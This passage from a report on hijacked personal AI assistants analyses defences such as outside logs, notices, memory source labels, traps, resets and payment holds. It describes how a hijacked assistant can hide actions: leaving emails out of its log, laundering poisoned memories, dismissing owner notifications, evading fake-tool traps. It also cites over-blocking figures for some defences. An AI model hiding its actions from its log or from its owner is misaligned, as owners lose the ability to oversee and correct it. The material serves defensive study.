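These inputs are invented for illustration. They assume a hijacker who sends two extra emails a day, an owner who has a 10% chance of catching the hijack at each review, and a supplier waiting for one invoice. The last row hardly depends on the supplier. If the assistant suppressed complaints there too, the mean would rise only from 3.1 days to 3.4.

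The constant daily chance is clearly wrong for the supplier, who has no reason to complain on day 5. If the complaint always arrived on day 40, the 18 days would become about 24. The assumption of independence is weaker still. A hijacker who changes the account number on an invoice the owner asked for adds no new recipient, and the owner may well overlook the number too. If one hijack in five were like this and surfaced only through the supplier, after 40 days, the mean in the last row would be between 10 and 11 days instead of 3. An owner therefore gains more from adding a safeguard that catches what the others miss than from speeding up an existing one.

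### A log the assistant can't rewrite

A log of the assistant's actions is useful only if a hijacker can't alter it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write their actions to a plain text file, which a malicious plug-in can overwrite.

One common proposal is to seal the log with a hash chain, in which every entry includes a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so that any later change breaks the chain. But the chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on aider, a coding agent. They altered its harness, the software that runs the model's tools and writes the log, so that it left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

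Comparing the log with a record that somebody else keeps works much better than reading the log alone. Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic between the model and the harness from outside the harness, then compared that record with the log. On runs with GPT-5.5, this caught 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. Panels of three people who had only the log, working from a different set, recognised 37% of 115 altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of the genuine ones. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

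*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that some outside record is necessary. The proof compares a month in which the assistant sends only approved emails with an otherwise identical month in which it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so no check of the log alone can distinguish the months, however well the log is signed. The mail server's records differ because the extra email had to pass through the server.

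For a personal assistant, the mail provider and the bank already keep such records. Every night, a program that the assistant can't change would compare them with the assistant's log and send any differences to the owner. The owner would learn of an email missing from the log the next morning. But some differences would be false alarms. SWE-agent, another coding agent, saved incomplete logs in 19 of 28 runs without anyone tampering with it, because its harness rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

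An outside log mainly helps the owner's own reviews catch a hijack sooner, because the owner can check a complete list of the assistant's actions. It wouldn't expose the purchasing hijack by itself. A poisoned note changes what the assistant does, but the software around it still logs the order correctly, so the assistant's log and the outside log agree. The owner still has to notice that the order is wrong. An investigator could then date the hijack to day 0 if the outside log goes back far enough, which wouldn't be possible at a firm that keeps only a week of logs.

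### Notices the assistant can't hide

The owner should be told straight away about a new memory drawn from outside content, a new mail-forwarding rule, a new payee, changed bank or delivery details, and perhaps a first email to a stranger. The message should come from the software that makes the change, not from the assistant, and go through an independent channel, such as an app on a phone the assistant doesn't control. It should quote the new memory or account number exactly, because a hijacked assistant's paraphrase could leave out the part that matters.

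Today's personal agents mostly keep their internal workings out of view. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers treat it as a bug when an agent's internal steps leak into the chat. Some agents have an option to display those steps, but an assistant that runs all day produces more of them than anyone could follow. Some agents also keep their memories in databases not designed for people to read.

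Notices can save more time than an outside log because they can arrive before any harm. In the purchasing example, the owner would receive one on day 0, when the assistant stored the hidden instruction, and another on day 9, when it used a new delivery address. If the owner has a 50% chance of recognising the problem from each notice, the dwell time is 0 days in half of cases, 9 days in a quarter, and the original 15 days in the remaining quarter, for an average of 6 days.

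Fifty per cent may be too high for the first notice. If a poisoned memory records only that a supplier has moved, the notice looks just as it would if the supplier really had moved. The owner would have to phone the supplier to find out, and most people wouldn't do that for every change of address. Changed bank details are a better reason to call, because they are rarer and a mistake costs more.

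The channel may also be less independent of the assistant than it seems. Gemini can already carry out tasks in some apps on an owner's Android phone, and an assistant with such access might be able to dismiss a notification before the owner sees it. Sending the notification to a second device avoids this, if the owner has one and checks it.

### Labels that follow a memory

Whenever the assistant stores a memory, the software labels it with its source, recording whether it came from the owner or from an outside document, and which document. Unlike a notice, which the owner sees once, the label stays with the memory. Software could then stop a memory with an outside source from triggering a payment until the owner has confirmed it.

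The model mustn't control the label. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes "laundering", in which an agent can summarise a web page in its own words and save a note that looks like one of its own harmless memories. To prevent this, trusted software has to attach the label when the agent first reads the page and carry it over to every later summary. *PerMIT* (2026) goes further and never edits a label. When the owner sees the exact text of an untrusted memory and confirms it, the software makes a new, trusted copy and leaves the original unchanged.

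*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a digital signature on an assistant's memory proves only that an authorised component wrote it, not that it is true. For example, an assistant that accepts a false email as true will sign a note that repeats the false information.

The best evidence on labels comes from *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026), which tested six current models as a back-office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. Each model encountered 150 planted items, such as a false payout account for a supplier. The planted items caused a wrong action in the following share of cases.

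| Model | No labels | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Showing the labels was nearly enough for four of the models, but an owner can't easily know whether a given model follows them, and the next upgrade could change whether it does. Telling the model to be careful is also unreliable. One of the four security rules that failed in Leong's tests required the model to verify where its recalled facts came from.

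Enforced labels shorten the counterparties' delay most. In the invoice example, the owner gets a question about the changed account number before the first payment goes out, whereas without labels the supplier notices the change after 40 days. But an owner who rejects the wrong number may assume it was a typing error and not detect the hijack, so the rest of it continues.

The labels help again once the owner does understand, because the software can delete everything that came from the hostile document. Motwani tried this at the end of each run. No planted items survived when the software used labels, but without them 67% to 93% of the saved items remained, depending on the model, because the assistant's notes didn't record their source. Motwani didn't measure how many genuine memories the deletion also removed.

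These results probably overstate how well the defence works. The planted texts were simple and were not adapted to it, and the simulated owner always knew the right answer. A real owner might check the supplier's account number against the same fraudulent email and confirm it.

### An identity of its own

When an assistant writes from its owner's address, recipients can't tell which of them wrote the message. The assistant could instead have its own address, with a line under every message saying that an assistant wrote it and giving the owner's phone number. The mail server should add that line, since a hijacked assistant could replace the number with the thief's. The owner also has to answer that phone rather than leave it to the assistant.

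This makes it easier for an unhappy counterparty to get past the assistant. If the phone number raised each one's chance of reaching the owner within a month from the earlier 10% to 30%, which is a guess, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would rise from 65% to 97%. The relative increase is larger when only one supplier is unhappy, because the owner's chance of hearing within the month triples.

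Giving the assistant a separate address also makes the owner's own messages more informative. If the assistant has no access to the owner's personal address, a supplier can insist that new bank details come from that address. Recipients could again be suspicious of a message from that address that doesn't sound like the owner.

Investigators would benefit as well. In an invented case that Zhao works through, a firm's mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. The account is shared, so a person could have sent the fourth email, and the records can't show whether one did.

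Some owners will dislike the idea, because a friend may be less pleased by a birthday message that an assistant visibly wrote. A labelled address also tells attackers that a program will read whatever they send there, which helps them write hidden instructions. This probably matters little, since Zhang and colleagues assume that someone targeting an assistant's owner already knows it. Impersonators can still copy the format, and a counterparty who is satisfied with the assistant's answers will never use the phone number.

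### Traps for a hijacked assistant

The safeguards described so far depend on somebody recognising a suspicious action. A trap is meant to remove that need by offering the assistant something it would touch only if an outsider were directing it. Security teams have long used traps against human intruders, for example by adding decoy passwords to a password file and watching for anyone who tries one.

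In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) added three fake tools to an agent's list of tools as traps. No legitimate task would call for these tools, such as one for sending data to an attacker's server. They also planted five fake credentials, including an administrator's password. Separately, the software flags any payment, email or web address outside the accounts and domains on a list the owner has approved. It checks each action before it runs, in less than a twentieth of a second.

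The test of AgentShield used 176 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. AgentShield raised an alarm on only 25.8% to 36.5% of all attempts, depending on the model, because the model did not follow most of the attack prompts, which left nothing to detect. It caught 117 of the 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. Too few attacks succeeded on the two open-weight models to give a useful rate. AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs, all on GPT-4o-mini.

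The figures for successful attacks are hard to interpret. In a comparison with another defence, Rassul and Rashid report that GPT-4o-mini obeyed 10% of 512 attacks and that GPT-5-mini obeyed none. Ten percent is about 51 attacks, but they give 129 elsewhere, so they presumably counted success differently in the two places.

Even with no false alarms in 485 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.79% by the paper's calculation. For an assistant with 20 tasks a day, that would mean a false alarm about every six days. The uncertainty is wider still because the runs covered only 97 different tasks, each repeated five times. None of those tasks raised an alarm from the approved list, but a real assistant regularly deals with strangers. In the monitoring example, it writes to one new recipient a day, and a strict list could flag every one of them.

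The list also accounted for most of the triggers. On GPT-4o-mini, it fired 120 times and the fake tools fired 15 times. The fake tools fired more often on GPT-5-mini, 59 times in all.

Attackers who knew about the traps didn't gain much. Rassul and Rashid wrote 48 attacks to evade them, some with full knowledge of the design, and ran them about 1,700 times. GPT-5-mini never obeyed. GPT-4o-mini obeyed 43 times, and AgentShield caught every case. On the open-weight models, AgentShield missed seven of 41 successful attacks. Some attacks warned the agent that a certain tool was a trap, but the agents still called fake tools 87 times.

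Traps such as fake tools, along with a good list of approved contacts, could cut the delay to nearly nothing in a crude hijack, because the first harmful action would set off the alarm. They would do little against a quiet hijack. AgentShield misses attacks that use ordinary tools to write to an approved contact, as Rassul and Rashid acknowledge. For example, a hijacked assistant could send a regular customer an invoice with the thief's account number. An assistant with a false fact in its memory would also be unlikely to use a fake tool, because it is still carrying out its owner's tasks.

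Fake credentials may be more promising for personal assistants than the test suggests. They never set off an alert in the standard runs because the agents had no need to open the files that held them. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a stronger setup where the software that runs the tools keeps the real credentials and the model has access only to fakes. Any password in the model's output is then a fake and a clear sign of a leak.

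Traps also produce examples of compromised behaviour that nobody has to label by hand, which detectors lack. Rassul and Rashid trained a classifier on runs that had touched a fake tool, using features such as how many tools the agent called and whether it gathered data before sending anything. The classifier recognised similar runs by models it had never seen, with no false alarms. They tested it only on compromises that had set off a trap, so it may miss the same compromises that the traps miss.

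### What the new standards would record

Several industry bodies are writing rules for how an assistant proves its identity and what its owner has allowed it to do. Most of the rules are still drafts.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Its authors work for companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. According to the proposal's tracking page, an IETF working group has adopted it and replaced it with a successor draft.

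The proposal gives every agent its own identifier and short-lived credentials, and keeps them hidden from the language model. When an agent acts for somebody, its access token names both the agent and that person. A mail provider could use this to tell the owner's actions from the assistant's, but the recipient of an email never sees the token. The proposal also doesn't count a click on "approve" in the agent's own window as permission. The service that issues access has to confirm it, for instance by sending a push notification to the owner's phone. If the cryptocurrency agents had worked this way, a hijacked agent couldn't have granted itself permission, though an owner who didn't check the address on the phone could still have approved the thief's address.

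The proposal requires a tamper-evident log of who acted, for whom, on what resource, with what result and when. Zhao found that the successor's equivalent list includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log that meets the minimum could therefore show that the assistant sent an email on Tuesday but not to whom. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) does ask for those details in its December 2025 list of security risks for agents.

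Payment companies are working on signed authorisations. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets standards for logging in, announced in April that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, starting from Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. FIDO describes AP2 as a model for secure delegation and verifiable authorisation, and Verifiable Intent as a way for users to authorise and control an agent's actions. The latest version of AP2 also covers purchases made while the owner is away, under instructions given in advance. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) gives the example of buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

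EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for card purchases by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment look up what the consumer had authorised. A card issuer that can see "train tickets, up to $200" could stop a $900 order for electronics within seconds, whereas the owner might not notice it until the next statement.

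But a signed authorisation can't show that a purchase served the owner. Suppose the owner has authorised the assistant to spend up to $2,000 a month on office supplies, and the hijacked assistant orders $1,500 of printer ink for delivery to the thief. Every signature is valid, and the authorisation would catch the theft only if it also specified the delivery address. The more details it specifies, the more often the assistant has to ask the owner for approval. Zhao adds that even a precise approval doesn't show what the person understood when giving it. Payment standards also don't apply when the hijacker copies files or cancels a contract, or orders on credit as in the purchasing example.

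Protection will probably stay patchy for some time. In August 2026, about two dozen companies formed another group to standardise authorisation and risk management (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. The law won't fill the gap soon either, because the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type, and many personal assistants may not qualify. Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute.

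### Alarm fatigue, privacy and lost convenience

The strongest reason to doubt all these notices and questions is that people stop reading them. In Anthropic's test, people were much less likely to refuse the dangerous command once they had seen 50 or more requests. The same habit could make memory labels less effective. In Motwani's simulation, the share of planted items that succeeded on Llama 4 Maverick rose from 5% when the simulated owner approved one bad request in ten to 15% when the owner approved half. The other models were much less affected because they mostly declined to use untrusted memories, which left the owner fewer bad requests to approve.

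The best remedy is to send fewer notices. An owner notified of every new recipient, at one a day, will see 50 notices within two months. If the notices cover only new payees, at perhaps one a month, reaching 50 will take more than four years. Fatigue over months may not work like fatigue within one session, but rare notices should still get more attention. Software can count the new recipients and contact the owner only when the total looks wrong, as in the five-day example. Zhao also suggests asking the owner for a single approval that covers a limited batch of actions, since constantly approving actions may lead people to trust the system too readily.

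Some detectors would raise enough false alarms by themselves to make the owner lose patience. Rassul and Rashid cite a 9.28% false-alarm rate for MELON, which runs an agent's task a second time with key data hidden and compares the results. For an assistant that does 20 tasks a day, that is nearly two false alarms daily.

Privacy is a problem mainly for the outside log. A complete record of an assistant's work includes the owner's medical letters, bank statements and arguments with relatives, and it would attract thieves. But the record needn't contain the text. In Zhao's example, the mail server keeps the recipient and a fingerprint of each attachment, which is enough to match an email against an approval without storing the file. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents by default and lets the owner disclose single entries. It doesn't guarantee that every action reaches the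 log, so it would still need a second record to compare it with. Using the records that the mail provider and the bank already hold adds little exposure, much less than having a new company store everything that passes between the assistant and its model.

Enforced labels made assistants less convenient in simulation. With no attacker present, they reduced the share of requests that Motwani's assistants completed correctly without involving the owner from between 89% and 100% to 86% on every model. The assistant had to ask the owner about each genuine fact from outside, such as a supplier's new account, the first time an action depended on it. It could then use the fact freely, so an assistant that deals with the same 20 suppliers every month would soon have little left to ask.

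A badly designed version annoys the owner more by repeating questions. When Motwani showed the models the labels but didn't keep trusted and untrusted memories apart, the software merged the owner's answers with the untrusted notes and marked the result as untrusted, so the careful models asked again. More than half of Gemini 3.8 Flash's questions were about something the owner had already told it, and it completed only 70% of requests without help.

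Defences that try to block attacks can also interfere with legitimate work. Rassul and Rashid report that TaskShield lets only about 2% of attacks through but also blocks about 30% of legitimate requests. CaMeL lowers the share of tasks completed from 84% to 77%. Notices and outside logs don't stop the assistant from working, so owners might leave them on even if they would switch off a stricter defence.

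## What limits a hijack that nobody notices?

Notices and logs help only if somebody reads them and recognises the problem. An owner can limit the damage in advance by letting the assistant's access expire, resetting it regularly to a clean state, capping its spending and delaying its first payment to anyone new. A reset can end an unnoticed hijack, while a spending cap only reduces the money lost.

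### Access that expires

A service can set an access token to expire and reject it afterwards. If tokens last an hour and a thief copies one at a random moment, the thief can use it for half an hour on average. The thief then has to steal another, unless they also have the longer-lived token that many services issue to renew short-lived ones. In the Drift case, 12 days passed between the first known theft and the day the companies revoked the tokens. Tokens that lasted one day might have ended the thefts much sooner, provided the thieves couldn't get new ones.

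Expiry does much less against a hijack, because the assistant keeps renewing its own token while it serves the outsider. Asking the owner to approve each renewal doesn't help much either, since an owner who suspects nothing will approve. The main benefit is for assistants that people have stopped using. Someone who tried an assistant in the spring and forgot about it is unlikely to notice a hijack in the autumn, but if its access lapsed in the summer, the hijacker has no accounts to use.

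### How much a regular reset helps

Suppose outsiders hijack a clean assistant after 60 days on average, with the same chance every day, and nobody ever notices. Without resets, the assistant will almost certainly be working for somebody else by the end of the year. If the owner resets it every T days, each hijack lasts only until the next reset, and the share of time the assistant spends hijacked is

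1 − (1 − e^−x)/x, where x = T/60

The chance that the assistant is still clean t days after a reset is e^(−t/60). The average of that chance over the whole interval between resets is (1 − e^−x)/x, where x is the length of the interval in days divided by 60.

| Reset every | Share of time hijacked | Average length of a hijack | Hijacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 48% | 56 days | 3.2 |
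| 30 days | 21% | 16 days | 4.8 |
| 7 days | 6% | 3.6 days | 5.7 |
| 1 day | 0.8% | half a day | 6.0 |

For short intervals, the share is roughly half the reset interval divided by the average time to a hijack. The 60 days is only an illustration. If the assistant reads 40 messages a day and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hijacking it, as assumed earlier, the average time is 250 days, and a monthly reset would bring the share down to 6%.

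More frequent resets slightly increase the number of hijacks, because each reset gives outsiders a clean assistant to hijack again. Resets therefore do little against a hijacker who needs only an hour, but they work much better against one who waits. In the purchasing example, the planted note did nothing for nine days, so a weekly reset would always have removed it before the first fraudulent order. A monthly reset would have had a 30% chance of doing so.

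### FlipIt

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models the question of how often to reset as a game. A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password or a computer. Either can move at any time, and whoever moves takes control. Neither player sees the other's moves, so a player can find out who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control minus a penalty for every move, even one made while already in control.

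In the simplest version, both players move at fixed intervals, each starting at a random moment. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the fraction of time the attacker is in control is half the defender's interval divided by the attacker's interval. An owner who resets every 7 days against an attacker who strikes every 60 would be without control 5.8% of the time, almost the same as in the table. The table's formula is also a FlipIt result, but van Dijk and colleagues derived it with the roles reversed, for a defender who moves at random and an attacker who moves at fixed intervals.

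Suppose a reset costs the owner as much as one day of control is worth, and an attack costs the attacker four days' worth. The game then settles with the owner resetting every 8 days and the attacker striking every 32, because neither side can gain by changing pace. The attacker is in control 12.5% of the time, but the attacks cost exactly as much as that control is worth, so the attacker gains nothing overall. If the owner resets a little more often than every 8 days, the attacker's best choice is to stop attacking. In this version of the game, the side with the higher cost per move always gains nothing overall, so the owner's priority should be to lower the cost of resets.

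This changes if the attacker can learn when the last reset happened. If resets follow a fixed schedule, the attacker can hijack the assistant again just after each one and stay in control nearly all the time. To make that unprofitable, the owner in the example has to reset more than once every four days.

Random timing removes the attacker's advantage, because if the chance of a reset is the same at every moment, knowing when the last one happened doesn't help to predict the next. Random resets that average one every four days also make this attacker give up. They are safer than a fixed schedule if the owner has overestimated how much control the attacker needs to make an attack worthwhile. If two days of control is enough, an owner who resets every four days on a known schedule loses control almost completely, while one who resets at random with the same average keeps it about half the time.

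In simulations, Van Dijk and colleagues did better still by combining the two, with a fixed wait after each reset and then a random one. Under their best schedule, scaled to the costs in the example, the owner waits about five days and then a random time averaging about two more. The attacker still gives up, and the owner resets about once a week instead of every four days.

### Where the game fits an assistant

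In FlipIt, as with a hijacked assistant, neither side can easily tell who is in control. Van Dijk and colleagues also had virtual machines in mind, because software can rebuild one from a clean image far more easily than a person can reinstall a physical computer. Meta's Muse already runs on its own virtual machine.

The attack costs in FlipIt fit less well. An outsider who sends the same email to thousands of assistants spends almost nothing on each one, so no realistic schedule of resets would make that outsider give up. Attacks in FlipIt also always succeed, whereas a real assistant ignores many hostile emails. The reset table handles failed attacks better because it depends only on the average time between successful hijacks.

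Time in control is also a poor measure of harm when one payment can be worth more than months of reading email. Van Dijk and colleagues intended the game for attackers who want lasting control rather than a single success.

FlipIt also differs in that players learn who was in control when they make a move, while an owner who wipes an assistant doesn't learn whether it had been hijacked. Van Dijk and colleagues describe the same imbalance for passwords: a thief can test whether the old password still works, but the owner who changes it never learns whether anyone had stolen it. An assistant's owner can partly correct this by saving a copy of its memory before each reset. Otherwise, the reset may destroy the only evidence of a hijack, and the owner won't know to warn anyone.

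Finally, *BG-FlipIn* (2025), an extension of FlipIt to insiders, points out that the resource in the original game is a single whole that nobody can partly control. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources, because an attacker often has to take over more than one to control a system. With an AI assistant, however, a single poisoned note, plug-in or setting may be enough. The owner has to clean all of them at once, or a malicious plug-in could write the note back the next day.

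### A reset that restores the hijack

The usual way to reset a computer is to reinstall the software and restore the data from a backup. If the backup contains the poisoned memory, the assistant loads it again after the reset and remains hijacked.

Resets become much less effective even if they miss the note only some of the time. If each weekly reset had an independent 50% chance of missing it, the share of time spent hijacked would rise from 6% to 15%. Assuming independence is too optimistic, because a backup that contains the note this week will probably contain it next week. The owner can't simply restore an older backup, since nobody knows when an unnoticed hijack began. The original email must also be deleted, as Leong's follow-up tests showed, or at least kept out of the assistant's reach.

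Wiping everything is more reliable, but it deletes much of what makes the assistant useful, such as its records of which supplier delivers late, how the owner likes to decline invitations, and what it promised a customer on Tuesday. If teaching it again takes an hour each time, the owner would spend 52 hours a year on weekly resets or 12 on monthly ones. Many owners would presumably give up on weekly resets after a month or two.

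A better compromise is to keep the facts the owner wrote or confirmed and delete the rest. This requires source labels like those Motwani tested, and it fails if the owner has confirmed a false fact. An owner could also keep a short file of standing preferences that the assistant can read but not change. The owner would then avoid most of the 52 hours, and a reset would still clear whatever the assistant picked up from its mail.

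### Spending caps

A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody ever resets the assistant. If the bank lets the assistant spend at most $100 a day and the hijacker takes it all every day, a year-long hijack would cost $36,500. At the hijack rate in the reset table, a monthly reset would reduce the average yearly loss to about $7,800, and a weekly one to about $2,000.

The bank or payment service has to enforce any cap on payments, and the assistant must not be able to raise it. Some banks set a cap by default. Singapore's central bank and the country's banking association announced a default limit on online transfers in *Additional Measures to Strengthen the Security of Digital Banking* (2022), along with extra confirmations for significant account changes.

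A spending cap low enough to protect the owner also blocks some ordinary payments. At $100 a day, the assistant can't pay a $5,000 invoice. The owner could set a high cap for suppliers the firm has paid before and a low one for everyone else, as long as the bank treats a familiar name with a new account number as a new payee. This would stop most large thefts, since the money has to reach an account the thief controls.

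It wouldn't have stopped the purchasing hijack, where the only cap is the supplier's credit limit. The firm could ask its regular suppliers to deliver only to addresses on a fixed list, which would be cheap and would cause trouble only when the firm moved.

### The first 72 hours

FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, also says it is most likely to recover a fraudulent wire transfer if someone reports it to law enforcement within the same three-day window.

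The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers. In 2025 it did this for 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. The rate was 61% for transfers within the United States, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. These figures imply a rate of about 52% for money sent abroad.

Most victims probably do worse. The FBI received more than a million complaints that year and started the process for about one in 260 of them, although many complaints involved no bank transfer. Victims also don't get all the frozen money back, at least not quickly. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) covers its programme for money sent abroad. Foreign partners froze half of the $362.6 million reported, and by the end of the year victims had received $95.5 million, or 26% of the amount reported.

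None of these figures shows how the chance of recovery falls from day to day.

Occasionally a bank catches a fraudulent transfer because another victim has already reported the receiving account. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had asked the receiving bank to freeze that account in March, after a home buyer in Missouri sent $1.3 million to it. The bank therefore questioned the new transfer, and the city's bank recalled the money. An owner who hasn't noticed a hijack could be helped in the same way, but only if the thief reuses an account that somebody has already reported.

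Splitting stolen money across accounts makes it harder to recover. The FBI reports that account takeovers can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks. A hijacked assistant could do the same, so a daily limit on new payees would be useful alongside the spending cap.

### Holding a payment before it leaves

Delaying a suspicious payment is safer than trying to recover it afterwards. In the United Kingdom, HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* let the payer's bank hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. To do this, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer by the end of the first business day after receipt. By the same deadline, it must tell the payer about the delay and the reasons for it.

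These rules wouldn't stop many payments by a careful hijacker. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, so an ordinary-looking invoice from a new supplier might not justify a hold. The rules also cover only sterling payments within the country that the payer has authorised, and it is debatable whether a hijacked assistant's payment counts as authorised. If the bank sends its questions by email, the assistant may answer them.

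A bank can delay payments automatically, without suspecting fraud. In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) proposed several such measures for discussion. Moneylife's *RBI's Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026) describes one that would delay transfers above 10,000 rupees to a new payee by up to an hour, during which the sender could cancel. Outlook Business' *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay for Transactions Above ₹10,000 to Fight Digital Fraud* (2026) describes another that would require a trusted person to approve vulnerable customers' transfers above 50,000 rupees. This approval would be more useful against a hijack than the delay, because someone other than the assistant would have to look at the payment.

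Singapore's banks already impose a longer delay. Since October 2025, they have rejected or held for 24 hours any transfers that together take more than half the balance out of an account with at least S$50,000 within a day. Customers can't opt out, according to OCBC's *Safety and Security*. A thief could probably get round this by taking less than half the balance each day. From an account with S$100,000, they could take S$49,000 on the first day and S$25,000 on the second, which would leave too little for the rule to apply.

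A delay helps only if the owner checks the bank account before the delay ends. Suppose the owner opens the bank's app once a week, on a phone the assistant can't control, and would recognise a fraudulent payment. The chance of checking in time is 0.6% with a one-hour delay, 14% with a 24-hour delay and 57% with a four-day delay. An owner who checks every day would always check in time with a 24-hour delay, so the delay should be at least as long as the usual gap between checks.

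Fintech News Singapore reports that customers have complained in the press about holds on legitimate transfers, including one to a customer's own account at another bank. Singapore's banks hold such transfers because they can't verify who owns an account elsewhere. For an assistant, delaying only the first payment to each recipient should be tolerable. A firm with one new supplier a month would have 12 delayed payments a year, mostly on invoices that aren't due for weeks, and the owner could release an urgent one from the phone.

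### Copied files and damaged trust

None of these measures can undo the theft of a file. CAISI's test attack emailed out the user's five largest files in one session, so even a daily reset would usually come too late. The harm is limited to what the assistant can open. A purchasing assistant doesn't need the firm's personnel records, and an owner can keep old medical letters in a folder the assistant can't open. But an assistant that has to ask for every old document is less useful, and the current mail it needs for its work may be the owner's most sensitive material.

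Resetting the assistant also doesn't undo the messages it has already sent. If it told 20 customers that the firm had changed banks, they will go on paying the thief after the owner has wiped its memory, and the reset assistant will have no record of writing to them. The owner may eventually recover some of that money, but will find it harder to win back a supplier who received a curt cancellation from the owner's address and has since found another customer.
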